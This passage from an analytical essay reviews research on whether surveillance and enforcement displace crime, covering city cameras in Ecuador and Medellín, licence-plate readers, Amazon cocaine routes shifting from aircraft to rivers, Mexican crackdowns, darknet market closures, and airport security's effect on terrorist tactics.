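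The percentages make the rise in crime on the outer blocks look bigger than it is, because those blocks had so little crime to begin with. An increase of 0.0022 crimes a month is one extra crime per block every 38 years. But about 28 blocks lie 400 to 500 metres from a camera standing alone, and together they would gain about 0.06 crimes a month, twice the 0.03 that the camera prevents on its own block.

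City cameras are usually close enough together to share many of their outer blocks, so the actual net effect is better than that. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez add up all the bands across the country and estimate a net fall of 12.6%, or about 490 reported crimes a month. Rodriguez Martinez's dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Crime* (2026) includes a chapter on the same camera system.

If the two economists had ignored everything beyond 500 metres and used the blocks between 300 and 500 metres as their comparison group, they would have missed the displacement, because those blocks received it. Crime there rose by roughly 0.0018 per block. The estimated fall on the camera's own block would hardly have changed, from 33% to about 35%. But crime at 200 to 300 metres would have seemed to fall by about 15% instead of 4%, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for diffusion of benefits.

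The comparison blocks in the Medellín study start 300 metres from the nearest working camera, the same distance at which the rise in Ecuador begins. Gómez and colleagues warn that any crime moving into those blocks would make the cameras look more effective than they were. But the cameras could see only about 120 metres, so a thief who just wanted to get out of view could do so in the 120-to-300-metre ring, which the study did examine. The result is therefore weak evidence against displacement to the next few streets, and almost no evidence about longer moves.

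Displacement can also take years to build up. In Ecuador, the rise at 400 to 500 metres was about 17% in the first year and about 70% after eight years. In Medellín, the average watched block had been under a camera for only about ten months.

Evidence from Newark, New Jersey, weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) compared places in the city that had cameras with a weighted mix of similar places that didn't, over 11 years. Car theft fell significantly only in the third and fourth years. Robbery may have moved nearby in the first two years, and theft from cars may have done so in years nine to eleven. Neither result was statistically significant, and a study that tests several crimes over several periods will produce a few such results by chance.

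Emergency-call data only partly support the Ecuadorian result. Calls about property crime fell by 9% on blocks with cameras, but total calls did not rise significantly beyond 300 metres. That may be because calls give a less exact location than crime reports, or because displacement is smaller than the crime reports suggest.

The long-run estimates are also hard to believe. By the seventh year, the estimated fall in crime on camera blocks was 130% of the original level. Crime can't fall by more than 100%, so the estimate could be right only if crime there would otherwise have risen a lot. It may instead reflect crime trends on busy central blocks and quiet distant ones diverging for reasons unrelated to the cameras.

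Even so, it seems more likely than not that some crime in Ecuador moved to unwatched streets a few hundred metres away, and the other camera studies give little reason to rule out displacement elsewhere. None of them suggests that displacement usually cancels the cameras' benefit.

### Plate readers

The 2026 study of plate readers in 216 American police agencies is the most informative evaluation of newer technology so far. Criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams released their study as a working paper and described it in City Journal. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) states that the company supplied the installation records but did not pay for the research or influence its results. Because the agencies switched on their readers at different times, a single national event is less likely to explain the 11% fall in vehicle theft.

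If thieves had turned to other crimes in the same town, other property crime should have gone up, but Mourtgos and Adams found no statistically significant change in it, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Mourtgos and Adams do not report testing whether thefts rose in neighbouring towns.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because vehicle theft made up only about a fifth of property crime in the sample. Even if every prevented car theft had become a burglary or shoplifting, other property crime would have risen by only about 3%, which the study could easily have missed. Car thieves can also switch to other kinds of car. Munyo and Rossi cite a study which found that electronic immobilizers in Europe reduced thefts of the new cars that had them but led some thieves to steal older cars instead.

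Earlier trials had stronger designs but tested readers mounted on patrol cars rather than fixed to poles. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 hot spots to patrols with readers and found no detectable effect on car theft. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's service for rating crime programmes, classes such patrols as ineffective. A reader that passes through occasionally is easier to ignore than a fixed one, so these trials don't contradict the newer result.

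One of the older trials, a 2013 study by Christopher Koper and co-authors, may have found displacement. Some officers patrolled with plate readers and others checked plates by hand. According to the Reason Foundation, drug crime fell in the following weeks on the routes with readers and rose by a corresponding amount on the others. Dealers may have moved to the routes without readers. But car theft fell on those routes, which dealers moving there wouldn't explain, so chance is a serious possibility.

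### Facial recognition and China's cameras

There is less evidence for police facial recognition. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, an academic study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, used differences in when cities adopted the software to compare their levels of violence. Homicide and other serious violence fell in cities that adopted it, relative to the others. The abstract does not mention a test for displacement.

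American police have mostly used such software to put names to images after a crime. Any benefit would therefore come largely from arrests, and an offender would gain little by moving a few streets away. A more basic problem is that the software may not have caused the fall at all. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted it earlier, and the study's explanation is that the benefits build up over time. But early adopters had much cruder software, and they may have been better-funded or more ambitious police forces that were improving in other ways too.

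China has installed cameras on a much larger scale. In *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Journal of Development Economics, 2026), Ma, Xu and colleagues studied Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019. Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, which would make the cameras look useless. To account for this, the researchers looked at which cities already had local camera manufacturers, because those cities tended to install more cameras for reasons that should have little to do with crime. They found that crime fell more steeply in cities with denser camera networks. The method fails if cities that make cameras differ in some other way that also reduces crime, such as faster economic growth.

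Comparing whole cities accounts for displacement over short distances, because a theft that moves to another street still counts in the city's total. If offenders leave for a city with fewer cameras, however, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Ma and colleagues report no test for this in their abstract. They found larger falls in crimes committed in public view, which fits deterrence but could also mean that some offenders switched to crimes out of the cameras' view. The study measures how many cameras a city had, rather than how much recognition software it ran on them.

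London's fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon are closer to the AI surveillance that police forces are now buying. The police evaluated the pilot themselves, using a before-and-after comparison, the weakest design of the group. The fall in crime they claim looks even less secure because the cameras rarely ran. Police made 173 arrests in 24 operations, one every 35 minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. That implies about 100 hours of operation in six months, a little over 2% of the time. The cameras could still have deterred people who didn't know when they were running, or removed a few prolific offenders, but those 100 hours would have had to produce a large effect.

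The published results include no figures for neighbouring areas, so they don't show whether wanted people stayed out of central Croydon. The police could easily test this, because they know which days the cameras ran and have crime records for the surrounding streets. If crime or arrests of wanted people shifted to those streets on operating days, that would be fairly direct evidence of displacement.

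### Crimes the studies don't count

Nearly all of these studies count crimes that victims report and that happen at a particular place. The Ecuadorian study uses property crime, and the plate-reader study covers mainly stolen cars. Drug trafficking, extortion and fraud rarely appear in such figures. Drug buyers don't report the sale, and people who pay extortion money are often too frightened to call the police. So if surveillance pushed a gang from street robbery into extortion or online fraud, most of these studies would show only the drop in robbery.

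Medellín is a good example because its criminals are unusually well organized. According to research cited by Gómez and colleagues, the city has about 400 street gangs, coordinated by some 15 mafia-like organizations. The gangs live mainly off extortion and drug sales, but they also tax local thieves and forbid killings in some neighbourhoods. A thief may therefore need another gang's permission to move to the next street, which could limit displacement for reasons unrelated to cameras. The study shows that fewer people reported crimes near the cameras, but it can't show whether the gangs earned less or changed what they did.

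Organized crime can adapt in ways that a map of offences would miss. One study in the CREST review, of new security measures at the port of Rotterdam, found that port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, helping smugglers past the checks or supplying information and access cards. The crime's location and purpose stayed the same, but different people were now committing it. CREST found only one study of this kind, and warns that researchers know far less about changes of tactics, targets and personnel than about changes of place, which is a particular problem for terrorism.

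Ecuador's later history shows that a fall in property crime can reveal little about organized violence. The camera study ends in 2019. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) reports an unprecedented wave of violence from 2020, in which organized crime "easily outpaced the system". Autonomía Digital is an advocacy group critical of the cameras, but the International Crisis Group (2025) also describes a state struggling to contain criminal groups almost two years into a military and police crackdown. The cameras may well have continued to prevent thefts, but the groups behind the violence were fighting over drug markets, and cameras that deter car theft give them little reason to stop.

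## How traffickers and online drug markets moved when enforcement improved

Crime reports rarely capture drug trafficking, so researchers study it through indirect measures such as killings, drug seizures, aircraft fuel sales and Bitcoin payments. These can detect moves much longer than the few hundred metres around a camera. In Brazil, they suggest that better control of the airspace over the Amazon pushed cocaine trafficking onto the rivers, and that violence rose in the towns along them.

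### From aircraft to boats in the Amazon

Before 2002, Brazil had very little control over the airspace above its part of the Amazon. According to *Landing on Water* (Pereira, Pucci and Soares, 2024), traffickers bringing cocaine from Bolivia, Colombia and Peru mostly used small planes. Between 2002 and 2005 the government built control centres and installed fixed and mobile radar, partly to tighten border control. From October 2004 the air force could also intercept suspicious aircraft and either force them to land or shoot them down.

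The obvious alternative to flying was to go by boat. The town of Tefé is 520 kilometres in a straight line from Manaus, the region's main transport hub, and the trip takes 14 to 36 hours by river. A boat carrying cocaine passes many towns that a plane would fly over, and its crew needs fuel, food and protection along the way. So if traffickers moved to the rivers, violence should have risen in river towns, especially on rivers that lead back to countries that produce a lot of cocaine.

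Pereira and colleagues tested this with homicide records from 1996 to 2020 for 269 municipalities in the western Amazon, leaving out the few with more than 100,000 people. They identified 16 likely trafficking rivers and found 67 municipalities on them. Each municipality got an exposure score for each year, which was the natural logarithm of total cocaine output in the countries its rivers came from. A town with one river from Colombia and another from Peru, for example, got the logarithm of those two countries' combined output. Towns off the routes scored zero. The researchers then estimated

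homicide rate = β₀ × exposure + β₁ × exposure × after + controls

where "after" is 1 from 2005 onwards and 0 before. β₀ captures how closely violence followed exposure before the interception policy, and β₁ captures how much stronger the link became afterwards. The controls allow for lasting differences between municipalities, for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and for trends related to characteristics such as income and population in 2000.

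With these controls, exposure had no detectable effect on homicides before the policy. Afterwards, it increased them (β₁ = 0.76), by about 5.4 per 100,000 people a year in the river municipalities. That amounts to about 1,430 deaths from 2005 to 2020, or 27% of all homicides there in that period.

The study is fairly good evidence that violence rose, but its figure of 1,430 deaths is an estimate, and nobody identified those deaths individually. A rough calculation from the published standard error gives a 95% range from fewer than 100 deaths to about 2,800.

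The estimate also depends less on cocaine output than it seems to. Exposure is zero off the routes and averages about 7 on them, so most of the variation is between river towns and other towns. A plain difference-in-differences that ignores output gives a similar answer, 6.3 extra homicides per 100,000. (That figure includes victims under the age of one. The preferred estimate excludes them because a few municipalities had very high infanticide rates that probably had nothing to do with cocaine.) The result therefore depends mainly on whether homicide rates in river towns and other towns would have followed parallel trends without the policy.

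The river municipalities differed from the others in ways that could have affected the result. The state of Amazonas contains 45 of the 67 municipalities on the river routes but only 16 of the 202 off them. The river municipalities were also poorer and more forested. Família do Norte, now one of the region's largest criminal groups, dates back to 2006, just after the policy began. Pereira and colleagues show that their result holds if the data end in 2015, before international trafficking organizations expanded in the Amazon. But that check can't rule out the effect of a local group that had been growing since 2006, and the group may have grown because of the river trade.

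Still, several other findings fit the story:

- Sales of fuel for small aircraft fell in the western Amazon after 2004.
- Cocaine seizures rose there much more than in the eastern Amazon, while marijuana seizures showed no such difference.
- Deaths from drug overdoses rose in exposed municipalities, as they might if more cocaine were passing through.
- The additional homicide victims were mostly adult men killed outside the home, and killings over land did not increase.
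- In two national newspapers, 10 of 16 articles about cocaine trafficking in the Amazon from 2001 to 2004 mentioned aircraft and two were about rivers. From 2005 to 2010, 64% were about rivers.

Together, these pieces of evidence make it likely that traffickers moved a substantial amount of cocaine to the rivers and that some people died as a result, though none would be convincing alone.

### Detection and the threat of force

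Brazil improved its ability to detect planes and permitted shooting at them at nearly the same time, so the study estimates the combined effect. Violence on the rivers didn't rise before 2005, which is weak evidence that radar alone did little. But the radar network was still being built until 2005, and the study measured changes against 2003 and 2004, so its baseline would already include any early effect of radar. The air force reported that irregular flights fell by 32% in the first few months after the interception policy took effect. This suggests that the threat of force mattered, though the air force had an obvious interest in showing that its policy worked.

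There may be no clear way to divide the credit between radar and the new rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar raises the chance of spotting a plane from 10% to 50%, and the rules raise the chance of stopping a spotted plane from 10% to 50%. The pilot's risk of being stopped starts at 1%. Either change alone raises it to 5%, but both together raise it to 25%. Of that 24-point increase, radar alone accounts for 4 points, the rules alone for 4, and the other 16 require both.

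The camera studies support the same conclusion, since live watching worked better than recording. The Amazon policy went further than most police forces could, because it also raised the punishment from arrest to possible death. Its results are a reasonable guide to what monitoring can do when a state backs it with force, but they probably overstate what monitoring would do without that force.

### Mexican roads after close elections

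*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) is a study of crackdowns more than of surveillance, because the pressure on traffickers in Mexico came from soldiers and police rather than radar. But it measured where in the road network the traffic went, which the Brazilian study could not do.

President Felipe Calderón began sending troops against traffickers in December 2006. Mayors from his party, the PAN, were more likely than others to ask for federal help, and they appointed the local police chiefs, who could pass information to federal forces. Because places that vote for the PAN differ from others in many ways, Dell used a regression discontinuity design, comparing municipalities where a PAN candidate won or lost by less than five percentage points and luck could plausibly have decided the winner. In 2007 and 2008 the PAN won 70 such municipalities and lost 82, and the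 two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 25 characteristics Dell compared.

Drug-related homicides were 27 to 33 per 100,000 people a year higher after a PAN mayor took office than after another party's mayor did. More than 85% of drug-related violence in Mexico consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increase occurred mainly in places that were probably the most valuable to control. Dell argues that crackdowns weakened whichever group held a town, and rivals then tried to take it. The number of major trafficking organizations rose from six in 2007 to 16 by 2011 as groups split. Most of this harm therefore occurred in the towns where the state had acted, rather than being displaced to other places.

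Dell built a simple model of the road network to look for displacement. In the model, each trafficker starts in a municipality that produces heroin, marijuana or methamphetamine and takes the shortest route to a US border crossing or a major port, avoiding any town where the PAN has narrowly won. The routes change whenever a new PAN mayor takes office. Dell then checked whether police seized more drugs in towns along the new routes.

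When a town gained a predicted trafficking route, the chance of a drug seizure there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%. Dell also reports an 18% rise in the value of seized drugs, but that figure depends heavily on how the calculation treats months without a seizure, so the change in probability is more reliable.

Extra policing along the new routes doesn't seem to explain the result. Dell tested this with cocaine, which comes from the Andes, enters Mexico mostly along the Pacific coast and usually takes different roads. Extra policing should have raised cocaine seizures too, but they didn't rise. Dell also assigned the crackdowns to towns at random 1,000 times, and the actual result was far larger than nearly all the random ones.

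Violence rose somewhat in towns that acquired a diverted drug route, where the monthly chance of at least one drug-related homicide went from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell describes these effects as typically small compared with those in the crackdown towns. The study provides strong evidence that traffickers rerouted, but it doesn't estimate what share of the drugs moved and what share stopped flowing.

### Darknet markets after police closures

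Online sellers can move their business without finding a new physical route. A darknet market is a website, reachable only through anonymizing software, where sellers list illegal goods and buyers usually pay in Bitcoin. The site often holds the payment until the goods arrive, and buyers leave reviews, so a seller with a long record of good reviews has a reputation to protect. Bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment, so once an analyst has worked out which addresses belong to a market, its trade is much easier to follow than smuggling by boat on the Amazon.

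*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used such records to study 24 closures. Police raids caused nine, administrators running off with their customers' money caused 12, and the other three were voluntary. Total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, and half of the recoveries took three days or less.

Five days after a market closed, the number of returning users trading elsewhere was 85% of the number the researchers would have expected if the market had stayed open. The other 15% didn't necessarily give up, since some may have come back in the second week. The figure also combines buyers with sellers, so it can't show how many dealers quit. Users who moved had traded far more than those who didn't, with a median of about $3,900 against $390, so the markets seem to have lost mainly occasional customers.

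About two-thirds of those who moved went to the same place, usually the largest market still open. Police could exploit this predictability. In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, without announcing that it was responsible. The University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (2017) reports that trade on Hansa more than doubled the following week. Meanwhile, the Dutch police had switched off the encryption of private messages on Hansa and were collecting street addresses. After 27 days they shut Hansa too and made the operation public.

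Estimates differ on how long the trade took to recover. The University of Sydney, which counted buyers' reviews, puts it at less than a month. *Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?* (Stanley, 2026) uses Bitcoin data from the company Chainalysis and reports a fall of about 60% and a recovery that took around six months. The two estimates need not match, because reviews reflect sales, while the Bitcoin figures count all money going in and out, including withdrawals. In both, the trade recovered, though losing two major markets at once seems to have hurt it more than a typical closure does.

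Hansa is the closest of these cases to surveillance, because the police watched users for weeks instead of just shutting down the site. To see whether sellers reacted differently, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced the histories of 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, a surviving rival, in July and August 2017. About half had previously sold on AlphaBay and 8% on both closed markets, but only 2% had come from Hansa alone. The remaining 40% had no traceable past. This group probably included both newcomers and established sellers who had abandoned their names and reputations to start again.

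Van Wegberg and Verburgh think the infiltration frightened sellers more than an ordinary closure would have. That's plausible, and it fits the trade-off between security and efficiency, since a seller who starts over is safer but has no reviews. But Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer sellers could have come from it. Among the 131 sellers with a known history, two-thirds had changed neither their usernames nor their encryption keys. And 220 is small compared with the 40,000 sellers that the US attorney general said AlphaBay had. Most of them must have gone elsewhere, stopped, or already had accounts on Dream Market, but we can't tell which from these data.

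Sellers appear to have become quicker at moving to new markets after a shutdown. In June 2025 European police closed Archetyp, which had served about 3,200 sellers and over 600,000 users in just over five years, according to Riehle (2025), in *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down*. Within hours, sellers were back on forums proving their identities to old customers, and many soon moved to rival markets. *An archetypal drug market*, from the organized crime research network GI-TOC, describes this recovery as faster and larger than earlier ones. Forum activity may overstate the recovery, because sellers who quietly retire are harder to see than those who reappear.

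Sellers have a harder time moving when their market serves one country. In *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, Waldner and Moeller (2024) followed 83 Swedish sellers after the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed. They found that the sellers rejected the market's intended successor. An international site may be a poor replacement for a seller whose customers are all in Sweden.

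### Did the trade return to the street?

If buyers turned to street dealers after an online drug market closed, overall harm could rise even as online sales fell. *Drugs on the Web, Crime in the Streets* (Zambiasi, 2022) compared daily US crime figures just before and after unexpected closures. Marijuana-related crimes rose by about 5% and returned to their earlier level within 18 days. Thefts, assaults, homicides and prostitution did not change.

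The size and duration of the effect are uncertain. Zambiasi's 2020 working paper found increases of 5% to almost 10% for marijuana, crack cocaine and heroin, lasting up to ten days. The published abstract reports an effect only for marijuana. Recorded drug crime also depends on how many dealers the police catch, and buyers who have just lost their online supplier may be clumsy at buying on the street. Still, in all the results, any move to the street was small and brief, which makes sense if another website was available within days.

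Stanley looked for a more serious harm, an increase in overdoses. The 2017 closures could have caused one because street drugs may be less reliable than drugs from a seller with reviews. He used an interrupted time series of national figures from 2015 to 2019 and found no sign of an increase. Deaths from synthetic opioids grew more slowly after July 2017, but the closures probably weren't the cause, because the same method gave similar results for dates when no market had closed.

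This test could easily have missed a real effect, because few American drug users bought online and the data were running 12-month totals, in which a few weeks of extra deaths would barely show. The result still makes a large, lasting rise in deaths unlikely.

### Why traffickers move further than thieves

In Ecuador, thieves seem to have moved a few hundred metres to avoid cameras. In the Amazon, traffickers switched from planes to boats on routes hundreds of kilometres long, and online sellers moved whole businesses to new sites within days. Organization may explain the difference, since a group with money and contacts can hire a boatman or set up a new account more easily than a lone burglar can move to another town.

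Organization is probably only part of the reason. Pereira and colleagues describe Amazon trafficking in those years as the work of many small groups, with no dominant cartel. In 2011 Brazil's federal police arrested 32 people who had pooled their cocaine shipments to save on transport but had no clear hierarchy. Small groups like this could adapt because they could hire boatmen and use the rivers. They also had a stronger reason to adapt than most thieves do. A car thief can choose another car or give up, but a trafficker with cocaine in Peru and buyers in Manaus has to get the cocaine to Manaus.

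The comparison also exaggerates the difference. Trafficking researchers looked for long moves, while most camera studies covered only the next few streets. Economists are also more likely to study a crackdown already known for its side effects than one that made traffickers quietly give up.

When these groups changed methods, they mostly switched to familiar ones. Pereira and colleagues describe the shift to boats as a sophisticated adaptation to a new technology, but traffickers had used the rivers before the radar arrived. Mexican traffickers took other roads, and online sellers moved to sites that worked much like the old ones. The smuggling gang in the worked example also tried another road first, and turned to fraud only when police watched both roads.

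The harm done by a move depended on whom it brought into contact with the trade. Boats brought cocaine, armed men and disputes over money into towns that planes had flown over, whereas a new website put few people outside the trade at risk. Irregular flights in Brazil fell by 32%, but a government that judged its policy only by that number would have missed the harm to those towns.

In *Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions*, Collins, Glantz and colleagues (2025) examined six cases, ranging from police access to encrypted phones in Belgium and the Netherlands to the break-up of a Mexican cartel. Neither enforcement nor any other major disruption had a demonstrable lasting effect on the drug market in any of them, and enforcement often made violence worse where the state was weak. They still see a use for enforcement in stopping any one group from becoming powerful enough to challenge the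 state.

Their conclusion about supply is probably right for large, established markets, but case studies are weak evidence that something had no effect, because cocaine use might have grown even faster without the arrests. In Brazil, Pereira and colleagues likewise could not estimate how much cocaine the radar and the interceptions kept out. If the amount was large, the policy may have saved lives elsewhere, but nobody has been able to compare that benefit with the deaths along the rivers.

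## What happened when airports and embassies were hardened against terrorism

A drug trafficker who loses a route still has to deliver the cocaine, but a militant group can switch from hijacking to kidnapping or assassination and still serve the same cause. Much of what researchers know about such switches comes from a rule that required US airlines, from 5 January 1973, to search all passengers and hand luggage electronically for weapons. Hijackings fell sharply, but researchers still disagree about whether other attacks replaced them.

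### The fall in hijackings

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 US aircraft between 1968 and 1972, but only 11 between 1973 and the autumn of 1976. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes estimated how much of the fall was due to better security. He fitted a model based on Becker's theory of crime to the years before mandatory passenger searches began. In the model, hijackings depended partly on the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He estimated that without the searches, and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 52 to 71 hijackings over the next four years, 41 to 60 more than there were.

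In addition to the searches, the US and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to return or punish hijackers. Cuba had long been hijackers' usual destination, but the share trying to get there had already dropped from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, which limits how much of the later fall in hijackings the agreement can explain.

Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, as some observers thought, by using the number of hijackings abroad as a measure of the fad. When he added this number to his model, the estimated effect of the chance of capture in the US stayed about the same. If the link between the US chance of capture and US hijackings were a coincidence, the US chance of capture should also have predicted hijackings abroad, but it didn't.

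Hijackings also fell outside the US, from 174 to 56 over the same two periods. The yearly rate fell by about 57% there, compared with 88% in the US. So a worldwide decline may explain part of the American one, though foreign airports were also starting to install detectors.

Landes put the extra cost of the searches at $194 million in 1974 dollars, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million per hijacking prevented. But he counted a hijacking as prevented even if the would-be hijacker carried out some other attack instead. If half of them did, the cost per attack prevented would be twice as high. Landes studied only hijackings, so he couldn't tell how many switched to other attacks.

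### How to look for substitution in attack records

Enders and Sandler looked at the other attacks. Their 1993 study covered transnational terrorism, meaning political attacks that involve more than one country through the victims, the attackers or the location. In simplified form, their method has four steps:

1. Count each type of attack in each quarter, so that hijackings form one series, kidnappings another, and so on.
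2. Predict each series from its own recent past and from the recent past of the others. This is called vector autoregression, and it picks up whether a rise in one type of attack tends to come before a rise or a fall in another.
3. Add a variable for each new policy that is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. This is intervention analysis, a form of interrupted time series.
4. Compare the effects across the series. If hijackings fall and kidnappings rise when the policy starts, they look like substitutes. If both fall, they look like complements.

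Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equations describe the attacks in each quarter:

hijackings = 4 + 0.5 × last quarter's hijackings − 3 × detectors

kidnappings = 3.5 + 0.5 × last quarter's kidnappings − 0.25 × last quarter's hijackings

"Detectors" is 0 before the policy and 1 after it. The minus sign in front of last quarter's hijackings means that fewer hijackings in one quarter go with more kidnappings in the next, so the two types of attack are substitutes.

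| | Hijackings | Kidnappings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before detectors | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| First quarter after | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Second quarter after | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7.25 |
| Third quarter after | 2.75 | 4.5 | 7.25 |
| Long run | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Detectors prevent three hijackings in the first quarter and six per quarter in the long run, because half of each quarter's fall carries over into the next. The long-run effect is the immediate effect divided by one minus the share that carries over, according to *STAT 520*, a set of university lecture notes by Hitchcock. Here that is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6. Kidnappings start to rise only in the second quarter, so a researcher who looked only at the first would have found no substitution. Additional kidnappings eventually replace half of the prevented hijackings.

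Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a one-for-one shift to other attacks that are complicated to organize, such as kidnappings. The rational-choice model would predict this shift for a group that wants hostages to bargain with and finds planes harder to seize.

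Attacks that the study classes as diplomatic incidents fell after the detectors arrived, even though airport searches don't protect diplomats at work. These attacks may have been complements to hijacking, so that they fell when hijacking became harder, or something else may have reduced them.

### Embassies

The US also strengthened its embassies. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, barricade missions fell and assassinations rose. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) describes a similar pattern in later research, with groups becoming more likely to attack staff outside the walls once embassies and military bases had better protection. An earlier study by Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) found that securing US embassies also put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

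This protective measure seems to have made the remaining attacks worse. Hostages often survive a siege, but a successful assassination always kills someone, so fewer attacks may not have meant fewer deaths.

The US National Science Foundation reports that Enders and Sandler found that transnational terrorist incidents as a whole became less frequent but more likely to cause death or injury. It lists governments' responses among the main reasons, along with a growing role for religious groups and amateurs. Since religious groups often wanted to kill as many people as possible, the trend might have been much the same even if no embassies had been fortified.

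These studies also complicate Enders's argument that defensive policies do little against terrorism. Enders and Sandler found that President Reagan's tougher line, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests. The 1990 study compared four policies, including the embassy programme and the Libya raid, and rated metal detectors the most successful, so a measure that leads to substitution can still be better than the alternatives.

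### How secure the finding is

American hijackings fell so soon after the searches began that the drop is hard to explain without them. The rise in other attacks is harder to attribute to the searches, because a search at an American airport has no direct link to a kidnapping in another country. As with any interrupted time series, other changes at about the same time could be responsible.

Other things changed besides security. *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010) argues that rivalry between groups, public opinion and political events all affect whether groups resort to terrorism, and that earlier research paid too much attention to government countermeasures. *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures* (Jenkins) adds that governments suppressed some of the groups responsible for hijackings. If those groups collapsed while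 others that preferred kidnapping grew, the totals would look like substitution even if no group had changed its methods.

*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review, found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. Five of its studies dealt with airport security. CrimeSolutions reports that their combined results showed about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The review found no statistically significant effect when all the events were combined.

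The non-significant total means the studies could not tell whether attacks rose or fell overall, so it does not show that the detectors merely replaced one kind of attack with another. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely cover the same events and are much weaker evidence than studies of five different countries would have been. The total also combines hijackings with bombings, assassinations, hostage-taking and deaths, which treats very different harms as equal.

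### Fugitives, extortionists and militants

Most hijackers of American planes were not militants. Many wanted a free trip to Cuba, some of them to escape prosecution. Others wanted money. In November 1971 a man calling himself D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with a $200,000 ransom and disappeared. Landes counts 17 later attempts to do the same, all unsuccessful and all before the end of 1972. These hijackers seem to have given up once it became clear that they were unlikely to succeed, before airports began searching all passengers.

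Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated terrorist hijackers from other hijackers. They analysed 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985 and measured the number of days between attempts. They then used a hazard model to estimate how policies changed the rate of new attempts. Three measures from early 1973 came too close together to study separately, so they combined them: metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba, and a rule requiring police officers at every US passenger checkpoint.

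The rate of non-terrorist hijackings fell by about 63% after these measures. The rate of terrorist hijackings fell by about 47%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies reduced non-terrorist hijackings and had no impact on terrorist ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The study included only 123 terrorist hijackings, compared with 700 others. A 95% range calculated from the published standard error runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth, so the measures could have worked very well against terrorists or not at all. The difference between the two kinds of hijacker was weak, as Dugan and colleagues note, and could easily have been due to chance.

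The study may also use the wrong start date for detectors in most terrorist hijackings. It treats every flight in the world as protected from February 1973, but foreign airports installed detectors gradually. Only five terrorist hijackings in the data began in the US, so nearly all began where detectors may have come later. Counting unprotected flights as protected would make detectors look less effective against terrorists than they were.

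In January 1972 the US ordered tighter screening for its own flights. Hijackings then fell abroad, where the order didn't apply, but not in the US. Something else was probably affecting hijackings in those years, and it could have affected the 1973 results as well, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring causes from dates.

Dugan and colleagues did not look at kidnappings or assassinations, so they did not test substitution directly. But their distinction between types of hijackers matters here, because a fugitive who can no longer fly to Cuba has no reason to kidnap an ambassador. Landes's 41 to 60 prevented hijackings therefore can't all be counted as attacks that militants could have redirected to other targets.

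### Why the studies disagree, and whether substitution is inevitable

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Landes and Dugan counted hijackings by anyone, including fugitives and extortionists, and found that better security greatly reduced them. Enders and Sandler counted transnational terrorism, and found that other attacks rose as hijackings fell. These results are compatible, because airport searches could have stopped most of the fugitives for good while pushing militants towards other ways of taking hostages.

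The transnational data exclude domestic attacks. If a group stopped hijacking foreign airliners and started kidnapping local businessmen at home, it would seem less active in the data. This substitution would make the detectors look more effective than they were.

Tracking individual groups would help distinguish those that changed their methods from those that disappeared. Gleditsch and colleagues did this for the broader choice between terrorism and conventional fighting in civil wars, matching groups in a database of terrorist attacks to groups in a database of civil wars. They found little evidence that groups replaced one method with the other, and more evidence that rebels increasingly used both together. In Sri Lanka, for instance, the Tamil Tigers fought a conventional war in the north and sent suicide bombers to the capital, which forced the government to divert troops and police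 to protect it.

This research didn't test a protective measure, so it doesn't overturn the findings about airports. But it makes it less plausible that a group has a fixed amount of violence to commit, and that preventing some of it in one place must lead to more in another.

The longer history of aviation looks more like substitution. According to Jenkins, hijackings worldwide fell from an average of 50 a year in the late 1960s to 18 in the 1970s and 1980s, while attempts to sabotage aircraft increased. A bomb on an Air India flight in 1985 killed all 329 people on board. Airports at the time checked for guns but did not routinely use equipment to detect explosives until the 1990s, so militants could still attack aviation with bombs, which the checks were bad at stopping.

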